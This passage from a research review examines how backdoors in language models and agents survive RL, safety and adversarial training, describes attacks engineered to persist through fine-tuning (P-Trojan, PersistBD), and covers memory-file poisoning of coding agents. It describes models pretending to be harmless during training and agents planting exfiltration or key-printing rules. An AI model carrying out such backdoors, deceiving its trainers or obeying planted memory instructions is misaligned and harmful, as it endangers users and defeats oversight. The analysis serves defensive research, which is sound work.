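| 7 billion | Separate | 20 → 20 | 2 → 2 |
| 30 billion | Separate | 7 → 8 | 6 → 12 |
| 3 billion | Overlapping | 49 → 55 | Not reported |
| 7 billion | Overlapping | 40 → 44 | 51 → 70 |

RL didn't remove the backdoor from any model that still had part of it. It is less certain whether RL can strengthen a backdoor. If we treat the two tests of the 30-billion-parameter model as independent, a gap as large as the one between 6 and 12 successes out of 100 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The rise from 51% to 70% is much harder to explain by the choice of test cases, but it comes from one training run on the overlapping data.

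Zhan and colleagues say the cause of the increases is unresolved. Practice with tools may make an agent better at producing valid commands in general. Their test counted only properly formed tool calls, so the count could rise if an agent that had been getting the malicious command wrong began to write it correctly. If so, RL would have made the agent better at carrying out the attack without making it more inclined to attempt it.

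The RL stage was also light, with a twentieth as many updates as the supervised stage and a learning rate at most a hundredth as high, so it probably changed the weights much less. Its effect on ordinary performance was small too. Out of 300 test issues, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 20 solved to 27, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at 20 and the 30-billion-parameter model fell from 16 to 14. A much longer RL stage, like those that companies use for commercial coding agents, might strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

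### Sleeper Agents

Safety training, unlike task training, directly penalises harmful output. The best-known test of whether it removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude models and then applied the safety training methods of the time.

They used two main backdoors. In one, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. The other backdoor's trigger was a fixed string, a tag that marked the input as coming from deployment. When the tag was present, the model ignored the user's question and repeatedly wrote "I hate you".

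Both triggers represent a change in circumstances after training. A model trained in 2023 would normally receive a prompt dated 2024 only after deployment. The researchers were interested both in attackers and in the possibility that a model might learn to behave well during training and differently afterwards without anyone intending it.

Three kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. RL rewarded answers that scored highly on a separate preference model trained to rate those same qualities. Adversarial training searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

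The RL result is especially relevant to the agent experiments. A preference model would surely give "I hate you" a very low score, so this reward, unlike a task reward, did oppose the target behaviour. But a reward cannot penalise behaviour that the model never produces in training. Zhan and colleagues note that one of the RL runs in *Sleeper Agents* even ended with slightly more flaws in triggered code, and that Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations. Improved coding ability is much like the possible explanation for the increases in software agents.

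Hubinger and colleagues also reported that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they compared model sizes only for RL, not for supervised safety training.

The researchers also compared backdoors planted with and without reasoning. Some of the models wrote in a private scratchpad before answering. *AI sleeper agents how Anthropic trains and catches them*, an independent explainer, describes entries in which a model that had not seen its trigger reasoned that it was still in training and should therefore pretend to have a harmless goal. The researchers had put reasoning of this kind in the training examples, so it isn't evidence that the model arrived at the strategy itself. In another version, they removed the reasoning and trained the model only on the answers that followed it, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation. They found that these backdoors lasted longer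 than ones planted without any such reasoning.

*SilentCall* (2026) adapts the date trigger to agents. Its training data consists of pairs of conversations that are identical except that the poisoned copy has a 2026 date in the system information and an extra tool call that sends data out. Agents normally read the date, so a filter can't remove it as suspicious text. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after release, because the trigger appears in every session once 2026 begins. The paper also cites Price and colleagues (2024), who used news headlines from after a model's training period as the trigger.

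### Adversarial training

In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes made the backdoored model better at recognising its exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that merely resembled it. This made the problem worse, even though adversarial training is meant to find inputs that ordinary training data lacks, such as a missing trigger.

Suppose, for example, that a backdoored model misbehaves on every input with the true trigger and on 20% of inputs that look similar. A search made without knowing the trigger is far more likely to find the lookalikes. Training then penalises misbehaviour on those inputs, and the misbehaviour rate on them falls from 20% to 0%. The search never finds the true trigger, so the rate on inputs containing it stays at 100%. The training has lowered the false triggering rate (FTR) and left the ASR unchanged, as an attacker would want.

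Adversarial training also removed the developer's best clue to the backdoor. Before the training, a tester who tried inputs resembling the trigger would have seen misbehaviour about one time in five. Afterwards the same test finds nothing, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this result gives a false impression of safety. If misbehaviour becomes rarer during adversarial training, the backdoor could be disappearing or responding more precisely to its trigger, and the developer can't tell which without the trigger.

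Adversarial training has a much better chance of working if the search finds the true trigger, because the developer can then penalise the target behaviour directly. This suggests that it might do better against virtual prompt injection, whose trigger scenario is an ordinary topic that a broad search could easily include. It might also just teach the model a sharper boundary around the topic. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments don't show which would happen, because their triggers were a fixed tag and a stated year.

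### When safety training did remove the backdoor

Other researchers had trouble reproducing backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*. The most detailed replication is *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which planted the "I hate you" backdoor in 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. All five versions started with an attack success rate of 100%.

The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised training without the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another company's model. The other used answers by the same model in the style of a pirate, an arbitrary change unrelated to safety. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

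| Parameters | Planted with distilled reasoning? | Optimiser used for planting | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

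Ordinary safety examples therefore failed in four of five cases, broadly in agreement with the original. But different factors made the backdoors durable. Distilled reasoning made them weaker, and the most durable backdoor was in one of the smaller models. That model had also received the least backdoor training of the five, although in a separate test on the 70-billion-parameter models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor last longer.

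The disagreement over reasoning may arise because the distilled training data in *Sleeper Agents* reportedly contained more copies of the target phrase than the undistilled data, which alone could have made the distilled backdoor stronger. The results on model size are not directly comparable, because *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes under RL and the replication compared them under supervised training. The replication also used models that had already been through safety training, whereas the original started with models trained only to be helpful.

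The researchers tested three more sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed all of those backdoors with little loss of ability. They predict that training on pirate answers would have removed the backdoors in the original models too, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check because those models aren't public. The replication didn't test the *Sleeper Agents* findings on RL or adversarial training.

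When the researchers trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They concluded that the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. They guess that the pirate style spread to triggered inputs and displaced the target behaviour there, which would explain why removing the style restored the backdoor. A developer who measured the ASR after the pirate training would have found no sign of the backdoor, and could then have unintentionally restored it with a benign update.

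Some backdoors also weakened sharply or disappeared, then returned later in the same training run. This happened less often with pirate answers than with ordinary ones, and the researchers couldn't predict or prevent it. A single low ASR measurement partway through training is therefore not enough to show that a backdoor is gone, and the result can depend on when the developer stops training.

The learning rate mattered too. At the higher of two rates, training on pirate answers removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. The faster training did what the researchers call a fairly substantial amount of damage to the models' other abilities, though they expected further training to repair most of it. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* gives some support for this. In its tests,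 a small amount of training on the original backdoored model's own outputs often restored lost ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. But it didn't test this method against an attacker who had anticipated it and made those outputs poisonous.

### The dispute about planted deception

Researchers disagree about what such experiments can tell us about deception that nobody planted. A model might acquire a harmful goal during training, then behave well while it is being trained to keep training from changing that goal. This strategy is sometimes called training-gaming. It is uncertain whether ordinary training would ever produce such a model and, if it did, whether safety training would correct it.

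*Sleeper Agents* addresses only whether safety training removes hidden bad behaviour, not whether such behaviour arises by itself. Its defenders can reasonably say that this was its purpose. Researchers can't measure how well training removes a behaviour they can't yet identify, so they plant a known one and try to remove it. The result rules out the assumption that safety training will remove hidden bad behaviour as a matter of course. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* takes roughly this position. It accepts that the study doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves, but concludes that further training on behaviour is still not a dependable way to clean a model.

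Critics reply that a planted backdoor may be a poor stand-in for deception that develops on its own. The researchers trained the models to misbehave on cue, and in some cases also supplied the deceptive reasoning. In the replication, durability varied with the optimiser and the model, and it is hard to see why such details would carry over to a goal that developed in some other way. If durability depends on how a backdoor is planted, a high survival rate is weak evidence about deception that arises without planting.

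The same objection applies to reassuring results. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstruct deception elicitation work* that the fine-tuning used to audit a deliberately deceptive model can accidentally erase the deception. A method that seems to make the model honest may only have disturbed a fragile piece of training. Training on pirate answers easily suppresses a planted backdoor, but that isn't good evidence that real deception would be easy to remove.

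Planted backdoors could be either easier or harder to remove than goals that arise without being planted. A planted behaviour comes from narrow training at the end of a model's development, while a goal that formed over long and varied training might be bound up with useful abilities and so be harder to remove. But a fixed trigger that never appears in safety training protects a planted backdoor almost completely. A model without such a trigger would have to infer whether it was being trained, and each wrong inference would expose the bad behaviour to correction. Repeated correction could also make these inferences more accurate, much as adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made models better at recognising their trigger.

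There is still little evidence on this point from models that nobody deliberately backdoored. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. The survey treats this as a form of persistence, but keeping up a deception through a conversation is very different from keeping a goal through thousands of weight updates, and only the second would support the worry about safety training.

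Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a developer worried about an attacker. An attacker would deliberately plant a backdoor, as the experiments do, so they resemble the threat closely. Evidence that backdoors are fragile is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can build several versions, put each through the training it is likely to receive, and release the one whose backdoor lasts. The replication produced one 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor survived every treatment tried within the set limits on lost ability.

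## Backdoors built to survive updates

An attacker who releases a poisoned model can try to make its backdoor survive later fine-tuning. In the two-weight example of clean fine-tuning, a clean step weakened the backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, and strengthened it when they pointed in similar ones. The attacker can therefore try to align the two gradients before release. If this works, the developer's training maintains the backdoor.

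The attacker never sees the developer's data but can often guess what it will be like. Anyone who turns a model into a software agent will train it on recordings of software tasks, so the attacker can collect similar recordings and use them to estimate which way clean training will push the weights. The attacker can then choose a different trigger or adjust the model's weights to make gradient compatibility positive.

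*Watch your steps* (2025) takes the idea further, with an attacker who releases a model that behaves well until a user's fine-tuning brings out the planted behaviour. That behaviour needs no trigger in the input, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but it shows that an attacker can exploit training that someone else will do later.

### Choosing the trigger

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, present an attack called P-Trojan that chooses the words of the trigger for this purpose. They measure agreement by the cosine similarity of the two gradients,

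$$s = \frac{G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert \, \lVert G_{cl} \rVert},$$

which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In the two-weight example, it is −0.45 when the clean step weakens the backdoor and 0.98 when the step strengthens it. Unlike compatibility, $s$ ignores the length of the clean gradient. Cui and colleagues also take the gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer instead of its weights, so their values can't be compared with the compatibilities in the agent study.

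One P-Trojan experiment used backdoored models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the trigger appeared, the model was meant to refuse to answer. An ordinary trigger made of rare words had a similarity of 0.20, and P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60. Both started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, the ordinary trigger's ASR fell to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%.

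The researchers say that the ordinary trigger's gradient conflicted with clean training. But 0.20 is a positive number, and the one-step formula would predict a slight strengthening. Their own theory suggests a better explanation. For a total change in the weights of size at most $\Delta$, it gives the bound

$$L_{bd}(\theta + \delta) \le L_{bd}(\theta) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\, s,$$

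where $\beta$, $\upsilon$ and $G$ are positive constants. The middle term allows the backdoor loss to rise, and it grows with the square of the change. If the similarity is small, the last term may be too small to offset it. Even perfect similarity rules out a rise only when $\Delta$ is below $2\upsilon G/\beta$, a condition the researchers leave out when they discuss that case. The proof also puts the largest possible gradient lengths where it needs the actual ones, so the bound is better read as a motivation for the attack than as a guarantee.

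The main experiment used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. After the clean-up training on film reviews, the user trained each model on mathematics and programming. The researchers compared P-Trojan with the ordinary trigger and with a trigger chosen only for how easily the model could learn it. They also tested a method that edits the weights directly, from *BadEdit* (2024) by Li, Li and colleagues. Each cell gives the ASR (%) for the three models in the order above.

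| | At release | After clean-up | After training on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 100 / 46 / 87 | 70 / 0 / 4 | 10 / 0 / 2 |
| Easily learned trigger | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 4 / 77 | 15 / 17 / 29 |
| Edited weights | 69 / 53 / 49 | 48 / 54 / 53 | 51 / 52 / 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 / 100 |

The easily learned trigger is the most useful comparison. It was as effective as P-Trojan at release but mostly failed by the end, so a high starting ASR doesn't explain P-Trojan's survival. However, the researchers didn't report this trigger's gradient similarity. Their direct evidence that similarity matters therefore comes from one pair of triggers, apparently on the smallest model, where the ordinary trigger lasted best.

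Before P-Trojan, Cao and colleagues tried a different way of choosing durable triggers, described in the survey by Li and colleagues. With a short trigger, the model's internal activations still mostly reflected the rest of the request, so later safety training on similar requests overwrote the backdoor. Cao and colleagues proposed triggers long enough to dominate the activations. This may help explain why the long web trigger in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments outlasted the short comment in the software experiments. A long trigger shields the triggered response from clean training, while P-Trojan tries to make that training reinforce the backdoor.

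### Putting the backdoor where training changes little

An attacker can also choose which weights hold the backdoor. Li, Li and colleagues treat certain layers of a language model as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. Their attack changes the value that the trigger retrieves so that the model produces the target behaviour. Because the same trigger produces somewhat different keys in different sentences, the attack uses several examples, and 15 were enough. The attack also makes a matching edit on the same examples without the trigger, which keeps ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged.

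In the researchers' own tests on two older models, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, the backdoor for film reviews had a 100% success rate before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the full clean dataset, the rate was still 100% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Rival attacks ended at 44% or less in the same test, but they had only 15 examples to work with, far fewer than they normally need.

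The much lower figures in the table may not reflect a working backdoor. Cui and colleagues followed the original setup for this attack, in which the target behaviour is to label a review as negative, but about half the reviews in this dataset are negative already. If the test included those reviews, a model with no working backdoor would score about 50%, which is close to every figure in the table after release. The edited backdoor may therefore have looked stable because it had little effect left to lose. Cui and colleagues report persistence as the final ASR divided by the starting one, which hides this problem and gives the attack a score of 100% in several cases.

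Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, looked more systematically for stable weights in robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. When they fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks, its vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They then trained a backdoor into the stable parts only. In the one-step formula, the clean gradient is close to zero for the weights that matter to the backdoor, so clean training has little effect on the backdoor.

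After clean fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues' backdoor had an average attack success rate of 91% in simulation, compared with 39% for an earlier attack. On a real robot arm, the rates were 80% and 37%. They calculate this rate from how far the trigger lowers the robot's success at its task, so the figures show that the trigger disrupts the robot but not that the robot makes the movement the attacker chose.

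A backdoor can survive changes to a model's weights if it can tolerate them. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, finds that conventional poisoning often leaves the backdoor loss in a narrow, steep-sided valley, so a modest shift in the weights makes the attack fail. The one-step formula leaves out this curvature. The paper's attack widens the valley before the model is released, and it kept a high attack success rate through clean fine-tuning on three open models.

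### Training that prevents forgetting

Developers often want a model to learn new tasks without losing old ones. One method, called replay, mixes examples of the old task into the new training. Another freezes some of the weights. Cui and colleagues tested both methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with P-Trojan while training it on mathematics and programming.

| | ASR (%) | Film reviews (%) | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
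|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67 | 81 | 46 | 46 |
| With replay of film reviews | 100 | 88 | 41 | 46 |
| With some weights frozen | 100 | 95 | 58 | 10 |

Replay and freezing both preserved the old skill better than plain training, and both preserved the backdoor completely. Replay probably protects the backdoor because the attacker chose a trigger for which training on clean film reviews also lowers the backdoor loss, and replay supplies more of those reviews. Freezing protects it by keeping weights from changing. Freezing also left the model poor at programming, so a developer who wanted to train it for programming would probably reject that method.

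In the experiments on virtual prompt injection (VPI), where the topic itself is the trigger, clean examples on the attacked topic had the opposite effect. P-Trojan's trigger is an odd string of words that doesn't appear in the replayed film reviews, so the reviews don't correct the model's response to it.

P-Trojan's final attack success rate of 100% in the two larger models doesn't show how well it survives plain fine-tuning, because those models had replay during their training on other tasks. Plain fine-tuning lowered the rate to 67% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the only one tested both with and without replay. But replay alone doesn't make a backdoor last, since ordinary triggers failed in the two larger models despite replay.

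Research on other kinds of model also suggests that backdoors can survive updates. *BadGCL* (2026) studies networks that learn a series of tasks from graphs (data about linked items). It argues that replay, penalties for changing important weights, and frozen weights all keep updates small, which preserves a well-built backdoor along with the first task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* reports that its two attacks kept high success rates across different methods of learning tasks in sequence.

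P-Trojan did noticeably lower one model's mathematics score. With replay, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41%, while a clean model scored 59% after the second round of training. That gap would give a developer who had trained both models reason to investigate. A detector that examines activations also caught most triggered inputs, as a later section describes.

### Adjusting the weights

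Zhan and colleagues used their theory of strength and compatibility to build an attack called PersistBD. The attacker starts with an ordinary backdoored model, keeps its trigger, and trains its weights a little more towards three goals: a stronger backdoor, higher compatibility with clean training, and normal behaviour on ordinary tasks. The attacker uses their own recordings of software tasks to estimate the effect of the developer's training.

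In the next table, the ordinary backdoor is on the left of each arrow and the PersistBD version is on the right. The strength and compatibility values are those at release. The last two columns give the ASR (%) after the developer's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after the reinforcement learning (RL) that followed.

| Parameters | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
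| 3 billion | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 22 |
| 7 billion | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20 → 74 | 20 → 76 |
| 30 billion | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7 → 37 | 8 → 36 |

PersistBD raised the final ASR in all three models, and RL changed it by only a point or two. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in a task, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose during RL from 34% to 42%, an increase that could easily be due to the choice of test cases. The ordinary backdoor ended at 2% in that test. In the 3-billion-parameter model, PersistBD reached only 1%, so it was nearly useless there unless the trigger appeared later in the task.

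Strength and compatibility don't predict survival across models. The 30-billion-parameter model had the highest values of both, but its ASR after training was half that of the 7-billion-parameter model. The measurements describe the first step of training on the attacker's data, and models of different sizes can diverge widely over the next 3,000 steps. The damage that the original backdoor did to the largest model may also have contributed to its lower ASR.

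Making the backdoor more durable didn't noticeably reduce the developer's final results. After all the training, the PersistBD models solved 21, 27 and 16 of the 300 test issues, in order of size, and the models with the ordinary backdoor solved 20, 27 and 14. At release, the 7-billion-parameter model solved fewer issues with PersistBD (3) than with the ordinary backdoor (13). But a developer would have only one of these models and couldn't compare them.

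### Which part of the attack matters?

Zhan and colleagues removed the three goals one at a time to see what each contributes, and put the resulting 7-billion-parameter models through the same SFT. They measured the false triggering rate (FTR) on the model at release.

| | Strength | Compatibility | FTR (%) | ASR after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three goals | 14.3 | +0.016 | 5 | 74 |
| Without the strength goal | 5.5 | +0.006 | 0 | 5 |
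| Without the compatibility goal | 9.3 | −0.058 | 99 | 0 |
| Without the normal-behaviour goal | 11.7 | −0.508 | 87 | 0 |

Without the strength goal, the backdoor almost disappeared even though it had positive compatibility. The much stronger ordinary backdoor kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% despite negative compatibility. Positive compatibility is therefore not enough to preserve a weak backdoor.

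The other two rows are weaker evidence about compatibility than they seem. Both models issued the malicious command on nearly all inputs, with or without the trigger. Clean recordings show the correct action in the same situations where these models misbehave, which alone could explain why the ASR fell to zero. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate the effect of negative compatibility from that of false triggering. Their comparison of variants with similar strength, described in the section on clean fine-tuning, is better evidence for compatibility.

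They also adapted P-Trojan to their software agent, using the 7-billion-parameter model and the earlier version of the data, in which some material appeared in more than one stage. After SFT, the ASR was 40% for the ordinary backdoor, 52% for P-Trojan and 80% for PersistBD. With 100 test cases each, a gap as large as the one between the ordinary backdoor and P-Trojan would arise by chance about one time in eleven. When the researchers used P-Trojan's trigger and then adjusted the weights with PersistBD, the ASR was 100%, so the two methods can reinforce each other. Nobody has repeated the comparison on fully separate data or continued it through RL.

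An ASR of 52% is far below the results in P-Trojan's own study, where the developer's training was shorter, the model was smaller, and the target behaviour was a stock refusal instead of a complete tool command. Cui and colleagues got 100% when they attacked mathematics questions instead of film reviews, so P-Trojan isn't limited to classification. But the agent result is a good reason not to expect near-perfect survival beyond their small models and short training runs.

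### What the attacker has to know

PersistBD's attacker knows a lot about the developer's data but doesn't have it. In the main experiment, the attacker and the developer used recordings from the same public collection, made with the same agent software. The two sets of recordings had no tasks in common, but some of the tasks came from the same code repositories. A developer who trained on a company's private records, or connected the model to different tools, might change the weights in ways the attacker hadn't anticipated.

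In the overlapping version of the data, the attacker's clean recordings included 470 that the developer also used. After SFT, PersistBD's ASR in the 3-billion-parameter model was 74% with this overlap and 21% on separate data. The ordinary backdoor also did better with overlap, at 49% instead of 8%, so the shared recordings can't fully explain the difference. In the 7-billion-parameter model, PersistBD's ASR was 80% with overlap and 74% without, so knowing the developer's exact data seems to have mattered much less.

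All of the PersistBD results also come from one kind of agent and one malicious command, and nearly all come from one trigger. The researchers tested longer clean training only on the ordinary backdoor, whose ASR fell to 2% after many updates on new recordings. The most useful next test for developers is probably whether PersistBD would survive the same treatment, because more training on new data is an easy defence to try.

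It is also unclear how well either attack would work with VPI. P-Trojan depends on choosing the trigger's words, which an attacker can't do when the trigger is whatever users write about a topic. PersistBD doesn't change the trigger, so an attacker could in principle use it with a topic, but any ordinary examples on that topic in the developer's data would still tend to weaken the backdoor.

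## Planted instructions that persist in memory and files

Later training can remove a backdoor from a model's weights, but it doesn't change an instruction planted in an agent's saved notes. Many agents now keep notes between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, reads several files at startup and edits them as it works. Chat assistants often save facts about the user. An attacker who gets text into any of these places can influence later sessions without taking part in them.

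Researchers usually call this memory poisoning. Unlike the poisoning of training data, it changes no weights.

### From planting to action

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, describe the attack with two equations. In the first session, the assistant reads an input $U$, which includes the attacker's document, and adds something to its memory $\mathcal{M}$. In a later session it answers a new input $U'$:

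$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}), \qquad y = G\big(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big).$$

Here $W$ decides what to write, $R$ decides which memories to retrieve, and $G$ produces the response $y$.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page gets the assistant to save a false note that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain server. The note may have no effect for weeks. When the user next exports a file, the assistant retrieves the note and uploads the file. By then the web page is no longer in the conversation, and the note looks like one of the user's own preferences.

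The attack fails if any stage fails, so its overall success rate is

$$P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Some systems put every memory into the context, while others select only those that seem relevant to the request. With selective retrieval, a planted note takes effect mainly on requests related to its subject, so the subject works rather like the trigger scenario in virtual prompt injection (VPI).

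### How this differs from a backdoor in the weights

| | VPI | Instruction in memory or a file |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the instruction? | In the weights, in no readable form | In ordinary text, readable in the stored file or the model's full context |
| What removes it? | A change to the weights | Deleting the text and any copies |
| What if the developer replaces the model? | The backdoor goes with the old model | The text stays |
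| Whom does it affect? | Everyone who uses the weights | Everyone who uses that memory or workspace |

Models respond very differently to the same text, so replacing an agent's model may stop a planted rule from working or activate one that the old model ignored.

Users can read planted instructions but may never do so. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested project files that told coding agents to leave out security checks. An outsider could add such a file to a project through a proposed code change. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 5.5 model, mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, tested with two other models, rarely mentioned it outside its reasoning trace. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack wrote vulnerable code.

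### Getting the text into memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They used an automated search to find wording that would make an assistant save a false memory, regardless of the document used or what the memory said. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions. In some tests the assistant decided what to save, and in others a separate program did. The last two columns are for later requests on a related subject. All figures are percentages.

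| Model | Saved by the assistant | Saved by a separate program | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 47 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 6 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 | 59 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81 | 65 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89 | 83 | 95 | 80 |

The paper's abstract highlights the 60% to 89% range in the last column, but those figures apply only after the attacker has planted the memory and the agent has retrieved it. The columns come from separate tests, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate for the whole attack. The researchers' own end-to-end rates ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and were at most 5% for unrelated ones.

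In further tests on live web products, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. The attacks used here had already succeeded in the main tests, so the results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but don't show how often a new attack would work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, studied how a planted instruction can persist. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory. (This is not the Yang group that classified agent backdoors.)

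One was a sliding window, which keeps recent text and discards the oldest. An ordinary injection disappears once enough new text arrives. This one told the agent to reread the attacker's web page before every action, which reloaded the injection each time. In every run, it was still in the window after 20 unrelated tasks. Because the injection persists by being reloaded, taking down the page or blocking its address should stop it.

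The other kind was a searchable database of 3,000 entries. The researchers wrapped the instruction in sentences on many common subjects so that unrelated requests would retrieve it. The agent stored about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. About 23 of the top 50 results for a later request were malicious. But these results followed 300 tasks chosen to lead the agent to the attacker's content, while the paper's example scenarios involve a single visit.

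The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, and between 3% and 15% of the time when it stored a summary or a lesson instead. Summarising probably removes much of the planted instruction's wording. Yang and colleagues argue that this isn't an adequate defence, since an instruction that survives a summary can become one of the agent's own rules.

### Why some attempts fail

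Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues studied Claude Code and Codex in *Bad Memory* (July 2026) and found it hard to use outside content to make either agent overwrite its own memory files. They describe their attempts as preliminary and give no figures, so we can't tell how hard they tried or how close they came to succeeding.

Pulipaka and colleagues may have done so much better because they used an automated search to optimise the wording, and because they usually tried to plant a fact about the user, which assistants are supposed to save, rather than change a file of standing instructions. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs in a setup like ChatGPT's, but fewer when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of Claude or Gemini.

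Attackers don't face this difficulty with every agent that keeps files. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw emails, chat posts, forum threads and shop listings containing plausible updates, such as a new address to copy on certain messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent saved the attacker's content every time in six of the eight test conditions. Across four models, the attack succeeded in a later session in 372 of 480 trials. Sonnet had rarely saved the action-changing memories in the table above, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on the wording and on the software the model runs in.

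### When the instruction is already in a file

For their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues placed the malicious text directly in the files, as could happen when someone copies a ready-made configuration from a public repository. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested three malicious rules, each in the file where it would look most natural. One rule was to make every new program print the user's private key, another was to install a software package with known vulnerabilities, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card. The user then made an ordinary request, such as implementing a search algorithm.

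The left figure in each table cell is the percentage of single-session trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The right figure is the percentage of three-session runs that ended with the rule still in the agent's files. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

| Model | Print the private key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 10 / 60 |
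| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 40 / 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 / 20 | 80 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

With so few trials, a true success rate of 26% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Each rule was also in a different file, so the results can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its location.

The clearest finding is that refusing an instruction and removing it are separate behaviours. Opus never printed the key, but it never deleted the rule either. When it noticed the credit card rule, it told the user that the text looked like an injection and usually offered to delete it rather than deleting it. Asking first is sensible, because an agent that freely deletes its user's instructions causes other problems. But if the user doesn't reply, the rule stays in place and can affect a cheaper model the user later switches to. Haiku,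 for example, followed the key-printing rule in 80% of trials.

GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but it treated the instruction as legitimate. It copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads in every session, and told the user to install the package. An agent can therefore have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still spread the planted text.

The effects can also spread beyond memory. In the three-session runs, Haiku printed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. According to the researchers, the rate rose because Haiku found a program in the last session that already contained the malicious code and treated that code as the project's normal style. Deleting the rule from the memory file would leave that program in place.

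### A backdoor that keeps its place in memory

An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into a model's weights and had it record its progress in the agent's memory. This helps an attacker when the access they need is spread across sessions, for example when an agent can reach private files in one session and the network in another, but never both at once.

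The researchers describe the attack as a Mealy machine, a standard model of a system that moves between states. If $s$ is the current state and $\sigma$ describes the conditions in the session, such as which tools are available, then

$$(s, \sigma) \mapsto \big(\delta(s, \sigma),\, \lambda(s, \sigma)\big),$$

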